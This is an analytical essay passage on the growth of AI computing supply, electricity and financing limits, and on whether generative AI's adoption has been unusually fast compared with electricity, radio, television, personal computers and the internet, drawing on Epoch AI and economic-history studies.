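New computing power grew even faster in 2023, about sixfold. Nvidia's H100 chip had just gone on sale as ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s and closely related chips in the third quarter of 2022, 260,000 a year later and 790,000 a year after that. H100 sales then began to fall as its successor, the B200, went on sale, much as one generation of memory chips displaces another. Growth in overall computing power appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds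 that the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

AI cannot increase its share of the world's chips indefinitely. Suppose it uses 12 percent of advanced logic wafers now, and its use grows by 70 percent a year while total supply grows by 15 percent.

| Years from now | AI's share of advanced logic wafers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
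| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 85% |

AI would need every advanced wafer in the world before the end of the sixth year. After that, its wafer use could grow only as fast as total supply, at 15 percent a year. If phone and computer makers kept half, AI would reach the limit in under four years. Once it did, total computing power would grow by about 70 percent a year instead of 150 percent, even with chips improving by 49 percent a year.

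AI is already near this limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers can still convert production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but doing so raises the prices of phones, cars and games consoles.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power, measured in basic calculations, rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, mainly because newer chips suit this work better. An agent's speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which has improved especially quickly in newer chips. This gain may be hard to repeat every year.

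The number of AI agents that new chips could run depends on the model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate how many chips the expected supply of HBM would allow, and estimate that two years' output could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. That may still fall short of demand. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

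### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. That share is modest, but much of the demand is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power capacity of the largest sites Epoch tracks, counting computing equipment but not cooling.

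| Site | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Not among the five largest |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Below the top three | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Most of the data centre estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is well within that margin.

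The largest AI sites have grown quickly, but the pace may be about to slow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, Colossus, needed 300 megawatts and used hardware that had cost $7 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If no bigger site opens before Fairwater Wisconsin reaches its planned size in the second quarter of 2028, the record will have taken about 16 months to double. Companies may announce larger sites, but any that have not broken ground would be hard to open much sooner.

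A dollar's worth of AI chips still draws about as much power as before, even though chips have become more efficient. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, but computation per dollar has risen by roughly the same factor. The power needed for each year's new chips therefore grows about as fast as spending on them. If spending rose by 70 percent a year and one year's chips needed 10 gigawatts, the next two years' chips would need about 17 and 29 gigawatts.

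A company can build a data centre faster than it can get a large grid connection. Epoch AI found that the largest sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power capacity. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that big new sites might have to wait up to seven years for a connection. New power stations also have to wait to connect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American plant that opened in 2023 did so nearly five years after applying to join the grid, up from less than two years for plants that opened in 2008. American electricity demand had barely grown for about 15 years, so utilities had little recent practice in expanding quickly.

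Some companies generate their own power instead. Elon Musk's company xAI started Colossus in Memphis with mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, and residents objected to the pollution. American factories also generated most of the electricity for their motors in 1909, but a factory owner then needed a generator of perhaps a few hundred kilowatts, while a large data centre needs a gigawatt. By late 2025 the biggest makers of gas turbines had orders booked for several years ahead, so generating power on site can also mean a long wait.

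If chip production keeps growing at its current pace, electricity could become the tighter limit on AI. Chips earn nothing until they are connected to power, and they soon fall behind newer ones, so companies with limited power have a strong reason to use the most efficient chips they can buy.

### Compared with early electricity and early chips

AI's physical supply is growing far faster than the American electricity supply did in the early 1900s, but no faster than the output of early integrated circuits. The first row below uses census figures for utilities' generating capacity, which rose from about 1.2 gigawatts in 1902 to 5.2 in 1912. The next two rows use the economist John Tilton's figures for American integrated circuits. The capital spending figures cover Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

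| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of US electric utilities | 1902–12 | 16% | 4.8 years |
| US integrated circuits, number made | 1963–68 | 205% | 7 months |
| US integrated circuits, value in dollars | 1963–68 | 81% | 14 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
| Capital spending of five big technology companies | 2023–26 | 70% | 16 months |
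| Power of the largest AI data centre | Since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months |

The number of integrated circuits made each year tripled, and each circuit held more and more transistors. Growth would be even faster if measured by what the chips could do, which is how Epoch AI counts AI chips. The dollar value of early integrated circuits also grew slightly faster than the technology companies' spending.

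But the scale was much smaller in 1968, when American companies made about $310 million worth of integrated circuits. The five technology companies expect to spend around $700 billion in 2026. Growth of 70 percent a year is harder to achieve at this scale. A small industry can triple its output by hiring a few thousand people and renting some buildings, but that isn't enough for an industry that already uses nearly all the world's HBM.

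The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because the utilities' figure covers a whole country while the data-centre figure covers only the largest site. The power needed by all new AI chips is a better match. It rises with spending at about 70 percent a year, still much faster than the utilities' 16 percent. The census figures also begin 20 years after Pearl Street opened, so they miss the first few years, when growth was probably faster. New Carlisle alone now has almost as much power for its computers as all American utilities could generate in 1902.

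### Doing more with the same chips

The same computing capacity can also do more work when each task needs less of it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on an exam of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

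Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies can probably charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower overall rate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Only part of this fall in price comes from getting more out of existing hardware. If better chips account for a factor of 1.49 in the 13-fold improvement, as the figures for performance per dollar suggest, a factor of about 9 remains, and some of that may reflect smaller profit margins or prices set below cost. A data centre that could answer a million exam questions a day might therefore answer up to 9 million a day a year later, using the same chips and the same electricity. Factories with electric motors had no comparable gain, because they could not double what they got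 from a kilowatt-hour by installing new software.

However, the questions people ask change over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices to separate three trends. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10 percent a year, and the price of a given quality of model fell by about half. But the buyer's cost per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use many more tokens. The estimate of about half is uncertain, because it changes considerably when the analysis leaves out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

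These results are compatible with a 13-fold fall because Roodman and Bye measure the cheapest way to do something AI could already do, while many buyers pay for the newest model and use more computing per task. If the data centre's users moved to tasks that needed ten times as much computing, it would complete about 900,000 a day, slightly fewer than when it started. Efficiency therefore helps most with routine work, such as sorting emails or answering simple questions. It does less to relieve a shortage of computing for the most capable agents, because users give them harder tasks as soon as they can.

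### Paying for the expansion

Technology companies at first paid for AI data centres out of the profits of their other businesses, but those profits are no longer enough. Epoch AI calculated that the five big companies' capital spending had grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow grew by 23 percent. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that spending had already overtaken it in the second quarter.

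Spending plans have kept growing. In January, analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for 2026, and by July they expected about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the 12 months to March, down from $26 billion a year earlier. Companies have turned to borrowing, leasing and selling shares, including an $85 billion share sale by Alphabet (The Decoder).

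Some of this money became more expensive to raise in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. A company whose share price falls by a quarter has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible political limits on building data centres.

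The largest companies are still profitable and could borrow much more, so a fall in share prices may not stop projects already under way. In August, before the fall, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. Smaller companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them out are more vulnerable, as are AI laboratories that depend on new investment. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and such spending can continue only if customers or investors keep funding it.

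No one could afford the current growth in spending for long. If spending of $730 billion a year grew by 70 percent annually, it would reach $2.1 trillion in 2028, close to 7 percent of American GDP today. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, already double its share before the boom. AI revenue would have to rise extremely fast to justify spending anywhere near $2.1 trillion a year.

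Doubts about financing can also slow the supply of chips well before anyone cancels a data centre. A memory maker that orders a fab in late 2026 will not sell many chips from it until 2029. It has to guess whether AI companies will still be buying on this scale then, and memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023 after overestimating demand for phones and computers.

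## Whether new technologies have been spreading faster over time

Half of working-age Americans were using generative AI within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release, a much faster uptake than that of computers or the internet. This would be less remarkable if technologies in general have been spreading faster over time, since each new one would tend to outpace earlier ones. To stand out, AI would have to spread quickly for a technology of the 2020s, as well as faster than those of the 1880s or 1970s.

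### How long inventions take to reach each country

The broadest evidence comes from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. For each country, the paper estimates each technology's adoption lag, the number of years between its invention and its adoption there.

Old records seldom show when a country first used something, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the way use grew later. Leaving out their adjustments for income, the curve they fit is:

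y(t) = a + b × t + c × ln(t - τ - D)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the amount in use, such as tons of shipping, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Because of the last term, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The term adds c/5 to the yearly growth rate five years after adoption, but only c/50 after 50 years. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country must have started using the technology recently.

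Comin and Hobijn take b and c from American data, then find the values of a and D that best fit the data for every other country. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788 and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

About two thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave plausible and precise results. Among these, the average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, which Comin and Hobijn (2010) revised to 45 in the published version. The lag was typically 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years after another. This trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after, so it began long before digital technology.

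| Technology | Invention | Average lag | US lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 25 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 years | 2 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 20 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 15 years |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 years | 26 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 8 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 5 years |

The averages probably exaggerate the decline, because the data stop in 2003 and Comin and Hobijn included a country only if it had more than ten years of figures. These limits would usually exclude a country that adopted the internet in 1998, but not one that adopted steamships 170 years late. Nearly all the estimated lags are 20 years or less for mobile phones and 11 or less for the internet, about the longest lags these data could show.

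The United States adopted most technologies early, so late adopters missing from the data cannot explain its shorter lags. But its lags fell less steadily, and the shortest was for the telephone.

The technologies in the sample also changed, from ships and railways to phones and computers, but lags shortened within steelmaking too. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates average lags of 68 years for the steelmaking processes of the 1850s, 48 years for the electric furnace of 1907 and 13 years for the oxygen furnace of 1950. So the shift from heavy machinery to consumer electronics does not fully explain the speed-up.

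Some recent inventions have still spread slowly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of two years for 4G mobile networks, but 23 for wind power and 56 for solar power. It also reports a lag of 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Its figures for electric cars begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, so that estimate may reflect the choice of dates more than buyers' behaviour.

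### Earlier arrival without equally heavy use

Poorer countries have been getting new technologies sooner, but they have not been catching up in how much they use them. Comin and Mestieri examine 25 technologies in 139 countries, measuring how long each took to arrive separately from how much it was used afterward. In their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach the rest of the world. For one invented in 1980, the lags were about 11 and 14 years.

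By contrast, the gap in depth of use between the West and other countries has widened. After adjusting for income, long-run use outside the West was about 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and about 25 percent for one invented in 1980. The average across all countries and technologies was 47 percent, somewhat below the 54 percent in the earlier survey. Relative use outside the West may have dropped just once, for technologies invented after about 1860, but a steady decline fits the data better.

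In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This finding and Comin and Mestieri's apparently conflicting one could both be true, because countries could catch up faster at first and still level off further behind. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measure how quickly the gap closes while a technology is spreading, whereas Comin and Mestieri estimate how large a gap remains in the long run.

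Fink and colleagues see signs that the long-run gap is closing for mobile networks. They put the depth of 4G use in developing countries at 135 percent of the level in advanced economies. But their measure counts people who live within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they own a phone. The figure is good evidence that companies built the networks quickly, but poor evidence of how much people use them.

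If AI reaches most countries quickly, that would fit the historical pattern, but it would not imply that people there will soon use it heavily.

### The trend among American households

American household data allow a more direct comparison with AI. Comin and Mestieri cite a 1996 study by Cox and Alm, which found that over the twentieth century, new products took less and less time to reach a quarter of their potential American users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) compares ChatGPT with a similar trend. It calculates how long technologies from electricity to microwave ovens took to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of households, and fits a straight line to the times for each percentage.

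The time new technologies took to reach 70 percent adoption fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time they took to reach the first 10 percent did not fall.

Extended to 2022, the lines predict about 8 years to reach 10 percent, 10.5 years to reach 30 percent, 12 to reach 50 percent and 13 to reach 70 percent. ChatGPT spread much faster. About 10 percent of Americans used it weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 percent did about six months later.

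The comparison counts individuals for ChatGPT but households for the other technologies. Epoch AI estimated ChatGPT's American users from its worldwide weekly users and the American share of visits to its website, then divided by the whole American population. A household counts as soon as one member has the technology, so ChatGPT's spread would probably look even faster if Epoch AI had counted households. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI also spread far faster than the trend predicted, reaching 50 percent adoption in two and a half years instead of 12.

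AI's lead is more certain than the trend toward faster adoption. Epoch AI included only technologies that had reached 70 percent of households by 2005, when its data end. A product launched in 1920 had 85 years to qualify, while one launched in 1990 had 15. The data therefore omit recent products that spread slowly, and even the internet did not qualify. This makes the time to 70 percent appear to fall faster than it did. The trend also cannot continue at the same rate for long, because the time to 70 percent would reach zero in the 2070s.

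The result for the first 10 percent is less vulnerable to this problem, because Epoch AI still found no trend when it included technologies that never reached 70 percent. Household products seem to have spread faster once they were established, but they took as long as ever to get established. This may be because makers still needed years to make an invention cheap and useful, after which wired homes and existing shops helped it spread.

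AI's fast early adoption is therefore hard to attribute to a general speed-up in the spread of new technologies, at least when measured from ChatGPT's release rather than from earlier language models.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Any claim that a technology is spreading unusually fast depends on which earlier technologies it is compared with. Researchers mostly have data on successes, because few people keep yearly figures for a product that failed. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major technologies from a database of 104, partly because many countries used them, and assumed that these 25 represent all the technologies invented over the period. Researchers cannot use a sample like this to estimate how often new technologies stall.

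AI is also a selected case. People ask whether it set a record because it spread so fast, and nobody asks this about the many products launched in 2022 that few people adopted. Among thousands of launches over a century, a few should spread much faster than average. Comparing AI with the fastest earlier technologies is therefore a better test of whether it is unprecedented than comparing it with a trend line through typical ones.

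Household samples also consist mainly of consumer goods, such as microwave ovens, which a family can use as soon as it plugs them in. Goods that need so little complementary investment should spread faster than factory motors or chips did, so we cannot infer from them whether the spread of power systems or industrial equipment has sped up. In the best comparison among firms, however, information technology spread more slowly than electricity had.

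Consumer goods are a fair comparison for personal use of AI, because starting to use a chatbot is much like buying a microwave oven. The comparison is poor for a hospital or bank that is rebuilding its work around AI.

### Radio, television and smartphones

People made similar claims about radio a century ago. *The Merchandising of Radio* (1925) states that radio had probably grown faster in its early years than any other industry, with sales rising from about $2 million in 1920 to $350 million in 1924.

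Westinghouse opened the radio station KDKA in Pittsburgh on November 2, 1920, and the United States had 556 stations by 1923, according to *The History of the Radio Industry in the United States to 1940* (Scott). *Bringing radio into America's homes* (Scott and Walker, 2016) reports that the share of homes with a radio rose from less than 1 percent in 1922 to 16 percent in 1926, 46 percent in 1930 and 67 percent in 1935. The 1930 census put that year's share somewhat lower, at about 40 percent.

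Falling prices do not explain this growth. Trade figures in Caldwell (1939), in *The Growth of Radio from 1922 to 1939*, imply that the average set cost $50 in 1922, $82 in 1925 and $122 in 1928. Part of the increase came from buyers switching from kits and simpler equipment to complete sets. Scott and Walker note that vacuum cleaners and washing machines needed door-to-door salesmen to overcome buyers' reluctance, while radio sold readily from the start. They suggest that radio was worth most to poorer families, who had fewer other kinds of entertainment.

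Television spread faster still. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* counts 8,000 homes with a set in 1946, when sales resumed after the war. The share of households with a set rose from 9 percent in January 1950 to 34 percent in 1952, 56 percent in 1954 and 87 percent in 1960, according to the bureau's *Selected Communications Media*. Early post-war sets cost several hundred dollars. Until 1952 many towns had no signal, because the government had stopped licensing new stations in 1948.

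Smartphones existed in the 1990s, but the usual start date is June 2007, when Apple released the iPhone at prices starting from $499. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and 56 percent in 2013.

The table gives the approximate number of years each technology took to reach each level of adoption. Radio, television and video recorders are measured by household, with video recorders counted only among homes with a television. Smartphones are measured among adults, and AI among people aged 18 to 64.

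| Technology | Counted from | 10 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1920 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Television | 1946 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Video recorders | 1975 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Smartphones | 2007 | No figure | Under 4 | 5 |
| Generative AI | 2022 | Under 2 | Under 2 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI's trend for 2022 | | 8 | 10.5 | 12 |

AI reached all three levels of adoption fastest. But radio and television, which appeared many decades earlier, also beat the trend for 2022, so beating that trend is much less impressive than beating television. The table also gives little support for a steady speed-up, since video recorders spread more slowly than television had a generation before.

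Television spread faster than generative AI once each had reached about 45 percent adoption. In January 1953, 44.7 percent of households had a television, and in August 2024, 44.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. Over the following two years, television gained 19.8 percentage points and AI gained 16.2. The two populations differ, but AI's lead comes from its first two years, and its growth since then has been fast but not exceptional.

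Radio and television also gained paying customers faster. About 9 percent of American households had a television four years after sales resumed, and nearly 5 percent had a radio by the middle of 1924. In April 2026, almost three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, about 2.9 percent of consumers were paying for a major AI service themselves. Much of AI's lead clearly comes from free access, although a monthly subscription is not the same as buying a television.

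Depth of use is harder to compare. Time's *Radio* reported in 1940 that 28 million of the 33 million American homes had a radio. About 84 percent of those homes tuned in every day, for an average of 5.1 hours. Daily use of AI is much lower, at about 15 percent of working-age adults in May 2026. But radio had been spreading for 20 years by 1940, and a family can leave it on while doing something else.

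### Apps that reached 100 million users sooner

ChatGPT was not the fastest-growing app on record. Threads, a social network owned by Meta, reached 100 million sign-ups within five days of opening in July 2023, while ChatGPT took about two months to reach an estimated 100 million monthly users. Everyone who signed up for Threads had used it at least once that month, so it also reached 100 million monthly users faster.

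Threads had a large advantage at the start because it was free and anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps. Many who joined soon lost interest, and in October 2023 Meta reported just under 100 million monthly users, no more than in the first week. ChatGPT had no comparable network to draw on, yet its weekly users alone reached 100 million that November and kept rising.

Epoch AI also lists the mobile game Pokémon Go, released in 2016, as a possible exception to ChatGPT's record. That claim is weaker because it is based on 100 million downloads, and some people download a game but never play it, while others install it on several devices.

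The time to reach 100 million users is a poor way to compare eras because earlier technologies had fewer potential users. Fewer than 100 million people worldwide were online in 1995, and the United States had fewer than 30 million households for most of the 1920s.

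## What must be assumed to call AI's adoption unprecedented

Companies that sell AI make the boldest claims about how fast it is spreading. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI "the fastest-spreading technology in human history". Its introduction, *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), bases this on a count of more than 1.2 billion people who used AI tools in under three years. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also write of AI's "unprecedented adoption speed" in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They attribute it to how useful AI already is, how easily it runs on existing digital infrastructure, and how little training people need to type or speak a request.

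They also compare AI with three older technologies. Electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, the personal computer took 20 years after 1981 to reach most American homes, and the internet took about five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two. Only the internet comparison measures roughly the same thing for both technologies. The electricity comparison is between American farms, which were among the last places to be connected, and American employees in general, 40 percent of whom were using AI at work.

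Others make narrower claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet did. The polling company Verasight found in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) that 64 percent of American adults had used AI in the previous month, and concluded that no major consumer technology on record had spread faster.

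Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, disagrees. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), he calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". He says hype gets people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and everyone else then tries the tools and keeps the ones that work for them. This mainly describes how people adopt tools, and the same steps can happen quickly or slowly. Vinsel does add that most people adopt a tool only slowly, once its usefulness is obvious. That is hard to reconcile with 62 percent of working-age adults using AI after three and a half years, though it fits the much slower growth in how heavily they use it.

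Esposito and Zhang find that AI's spread at work has been "fast but not without precedent", largely because they count from 2019 instead of 2022.

### The start date

Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge in a footnote that three popular computers were already on sale in 1977, but the IBM PC was the first to sell more than a million. Counting from 1977 would make the personal computer look slower, so choosing 1981 makes AI look slower by comparison.

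Esposito and Zhang instead divide each technology's history into stages and compare the technologies from the same stage.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and Pearl Street, 1879–82 | Power line from Niagara to Buffalo, 1896 | No date |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
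| Internet | No date | Commercial opening, 1995 | No date |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | GPT-2, a language model, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

They count years from the first usable product. The next table gives their figures for use at work, with years counted both this way and the way Bick and colleagues count them.

| Technology and date | Share of workers using it | Years from first usable product | Years from first mass-market product |
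|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Personal computer, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | 5.5 | Under 2 |
| Generative AI, mid-2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

AI is about level with the internet on the first clock and nearly twice as fast on the second. AI use at work passed 42 percent around the end of 2025, so AI and the internet would tie if AI's count began in about the second half of 2019. Counting from GPT-2's release in February of that year would put AI slightly behind.

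However, GPT-2 is a poor match for the other products in its column. It could continue a piece of text, but using it took some programming, and OpenAI at first released only a small version. Hardly anyone used it at work. By contrast, a buyer could take an Apple II home and switch it on, and an ordinary family could subscribe to an internet service in 1995.

This count also leaves out years of earlier internet use. University researchers were sending email over the internet long before 1995, and Comin and Hobijn date its invention to 1983. If AI's adoption is counted from a research release, the internet's should probably be counted from no later than 1983, and from that year it took 18 years to reach 42 percent of workers. Electricity's count starts similarly late, since Pearl Street had paying customers 14 years before power from Niagara reached Buffalo.

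GPT-3, released in 2020, is easier to defend as a first usable product because other companies could build writing tools on it. Counting from then, AI took about six years to reach 45 percent of workers, roughly as long as the internet took to reach 42 percent. Epoch AI notes that starting from 2020 would add only two years to its own estimates, which would still leave AI ahead of the trend for household technologies.

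AI has spread faster than the personal computer, whichever stage of development the count starts from. AI took about 14 years from AlexNet to reach 45 percent of workers, while computers took 22 years from the microprocessor to reach 46 percent. The gap is proportionally larger when counted from the first usable product (7 years against 16) and largest from the mass-market product (3.5 against 12). AI looks slower only when the two are counted from different stages, such as AI from AlexNet and computers from the IBM PC.

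The internet's figures are less reliable. Use at work jumped from 26 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001, but had not risen further by 2003. A change in the survey's questions about the internet may explain part of that jump. If so, the internet spread more slowly than the table suggests.

The fairest starting date depends on the question. A measure of how quickly people take up a product once they can get it should start with ChatGPT for AI, the IBM PC or perhaps the Apple II for personal computers, and 1995 for the internet. Measuring how long a society takes to go from a working device to general use requires a much earlier date, as when historians count electricity from 1882 or semiconductors from 1947. The equivalent date for AI is 2012 or earlier.

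### People, households, firms and work

AI's lead is largest when we count individuals, and it comes mostly from use outside work. In their first results, Bick and colleagues found that 34 percent of adults used AI outside work after two years, while 5 percent used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC. Those results showed nearly equal adoption at work, and the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still describes the two as equally fast there, although the corrected data put AI ahead at work too.

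Microsoft's figure of 1.2 billion also counts individuals, but as a total instead of a share of the population, which favours recent technologies. When Pearl Street opened, 1.2 billion people would have been roughly four fifths of everyone alive. The figure also includes people who tried AI and stopped. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. That is a little under a billion people, fewer than the 1.2 billion the company had reported several months earlier.

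Microsoft's estimate for the United States makes its claim about the internet harder to defend. It puts American use of AI at 31.3 percent just over three years after ChatGPT's release. About 20 percent of Americans used the internet two years after it opened commercially, and about 40 percent did after five, so internet use was probably near 30 percent at the same point. By Microsoft's estimate, then, AI is barely ahead. The surveys find nearly twice as much AI use, which puts AI clearly ahead. They are probably more accurate, because Microsoft has little data on what people do on their phones.

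Esposito and Zhang again find AI level with the internet in home use. Five or six years after GPT-2, between 39 and 45 percent of adults used AI. The internet had reached that share of households by its fifth year, while computers took 22 years from 1977 and electric service 26 years from 1896. But counting AI by household, as the internet was counted, would raise its figure, and the Census Bureau's 57 percent for mid-2025 would probably put AI somewhat ahead of the internet.

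AI adoption is lower when measured by firm, and there is no good historical figure to compare it with. About 24 percent of American employers used AI by October 2026. Esposito and Zhang point out that this is close to the share of workers who used computers seven years after 1977, but the two shares aren't equivalent, because a firm can count as a user when only one of its employees uses AI. A proper comparison would require knowing what share of firms had any computer in the early 1980s.

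Counting firms rather than workers can change how AI's adoption compares with the internet's. The internet had reached 42 percent of workers after six years. By the figures TechInformed lists, AI after three years was far behind if we count firms (18 percent), level if we count workers (41 percent) and far ahead if we count everyone whose employer had adopted it (78 percent).

The share of work done is the strictest measure and the closest to the horsepower figures for electric motors. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of American working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 percent to 6.3 percent between roughly August 2024 and May 2026.

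Electric motors took six years to go from about 4 percent of the power in American factories, in 1898, to about 10 percent, in 1904. If AI's share of working hours keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 10 percent in the spring of 2029, less than five years after it passed 4 percent. But Harvard's tracker gives a lower figure for August 2026, 5.3 percent. If that is closer to the underlying trend, the rise from 4 to 10 percent will take almost ten years. So AI may be spreading through work somewhat faster than motors spread through factories, or considerably more slowly.

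Even this comparison probably favors AI, because a motor did all the work of turning its machine, while an hour of AI use is mostly an hour of a person's own work. The time workers say AI saved them may be a better measure, and it rose only from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of working hours.

### Comparing a chatbot account with a wired house

A family that wired its house in 1920 had spent money it could not get back and almost certainly went on using electricity, whereas a person can open a chatbot account in a few minutes. Wiring a house is therefore much stronger evidence that the adopter expected to gain a lot. Vinsel observes that people who buy something useless put it in the garage and forget about it, and a free account is even easier to forget.

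The best surveys avoid part of this problem by measuring current use, and most of the people they count use AI every week. But a weekly user of a free chatbot has committed less than a household with a single electric lamp, because the household paid for its power.

Bick and colleagues warn that similar rates of use for computers and AI at work may not mean similar benefits, because AI costs much less to adopt. A firm in 1984 bought a computer only if it expected a return of several thousand dollars, while workers today will use a free chatbot if it saves them ten minutes.

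Chatbots spread faster because they are cheap and easy to use. That speed is real, so it would be wrong to correct for cheapness as though it were a measurement error, but we can infer less from it. A plant that had installed motors throughout had already done much of the reorganisation that made them productive, while a company whose staff have chatbot accounts may not have started reorganising.

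Sarma and colleagues report that many people who expect AI to transform the economy quickly also regard sign-ups as the wrong benchmark, because their argument is about what happens once much more capable systems exist. They also point out that electricity's productivity gains came late, so the lack of large gains from AI so far is no evidence that it will have little effect. That is a fair reply to people who think AI is useless, but those who make it concede that AI has not yet broken any record for deep use.

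Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, judges AI by how much it has changed ordinary life. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he calls it a "rounding error" in areas such as family, food and transport, and thinks it is in the first half-decade of a 50-year process. He contrasts it with the industrial revolutions, which gave people cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and better light. But those goods arrived over many decades. An American in 1886, four years after Pearl Street opened, would have noticed even less change from electricity than people now notice from AI. AI has been slow by Lambert's measure, but it is too early to say it has been slower than earlier technologies.

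### What AI owes to older networks

Microsoft finds that AI spreads fastest where internet connections and other digital infrastructure are strongest, and that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it. Appel and colleagues also attribute AI's speed partly to existing infrastructure. So the companies that call AI's adoption unprecedented credit some of its speed to infrastructure that others built earlier.

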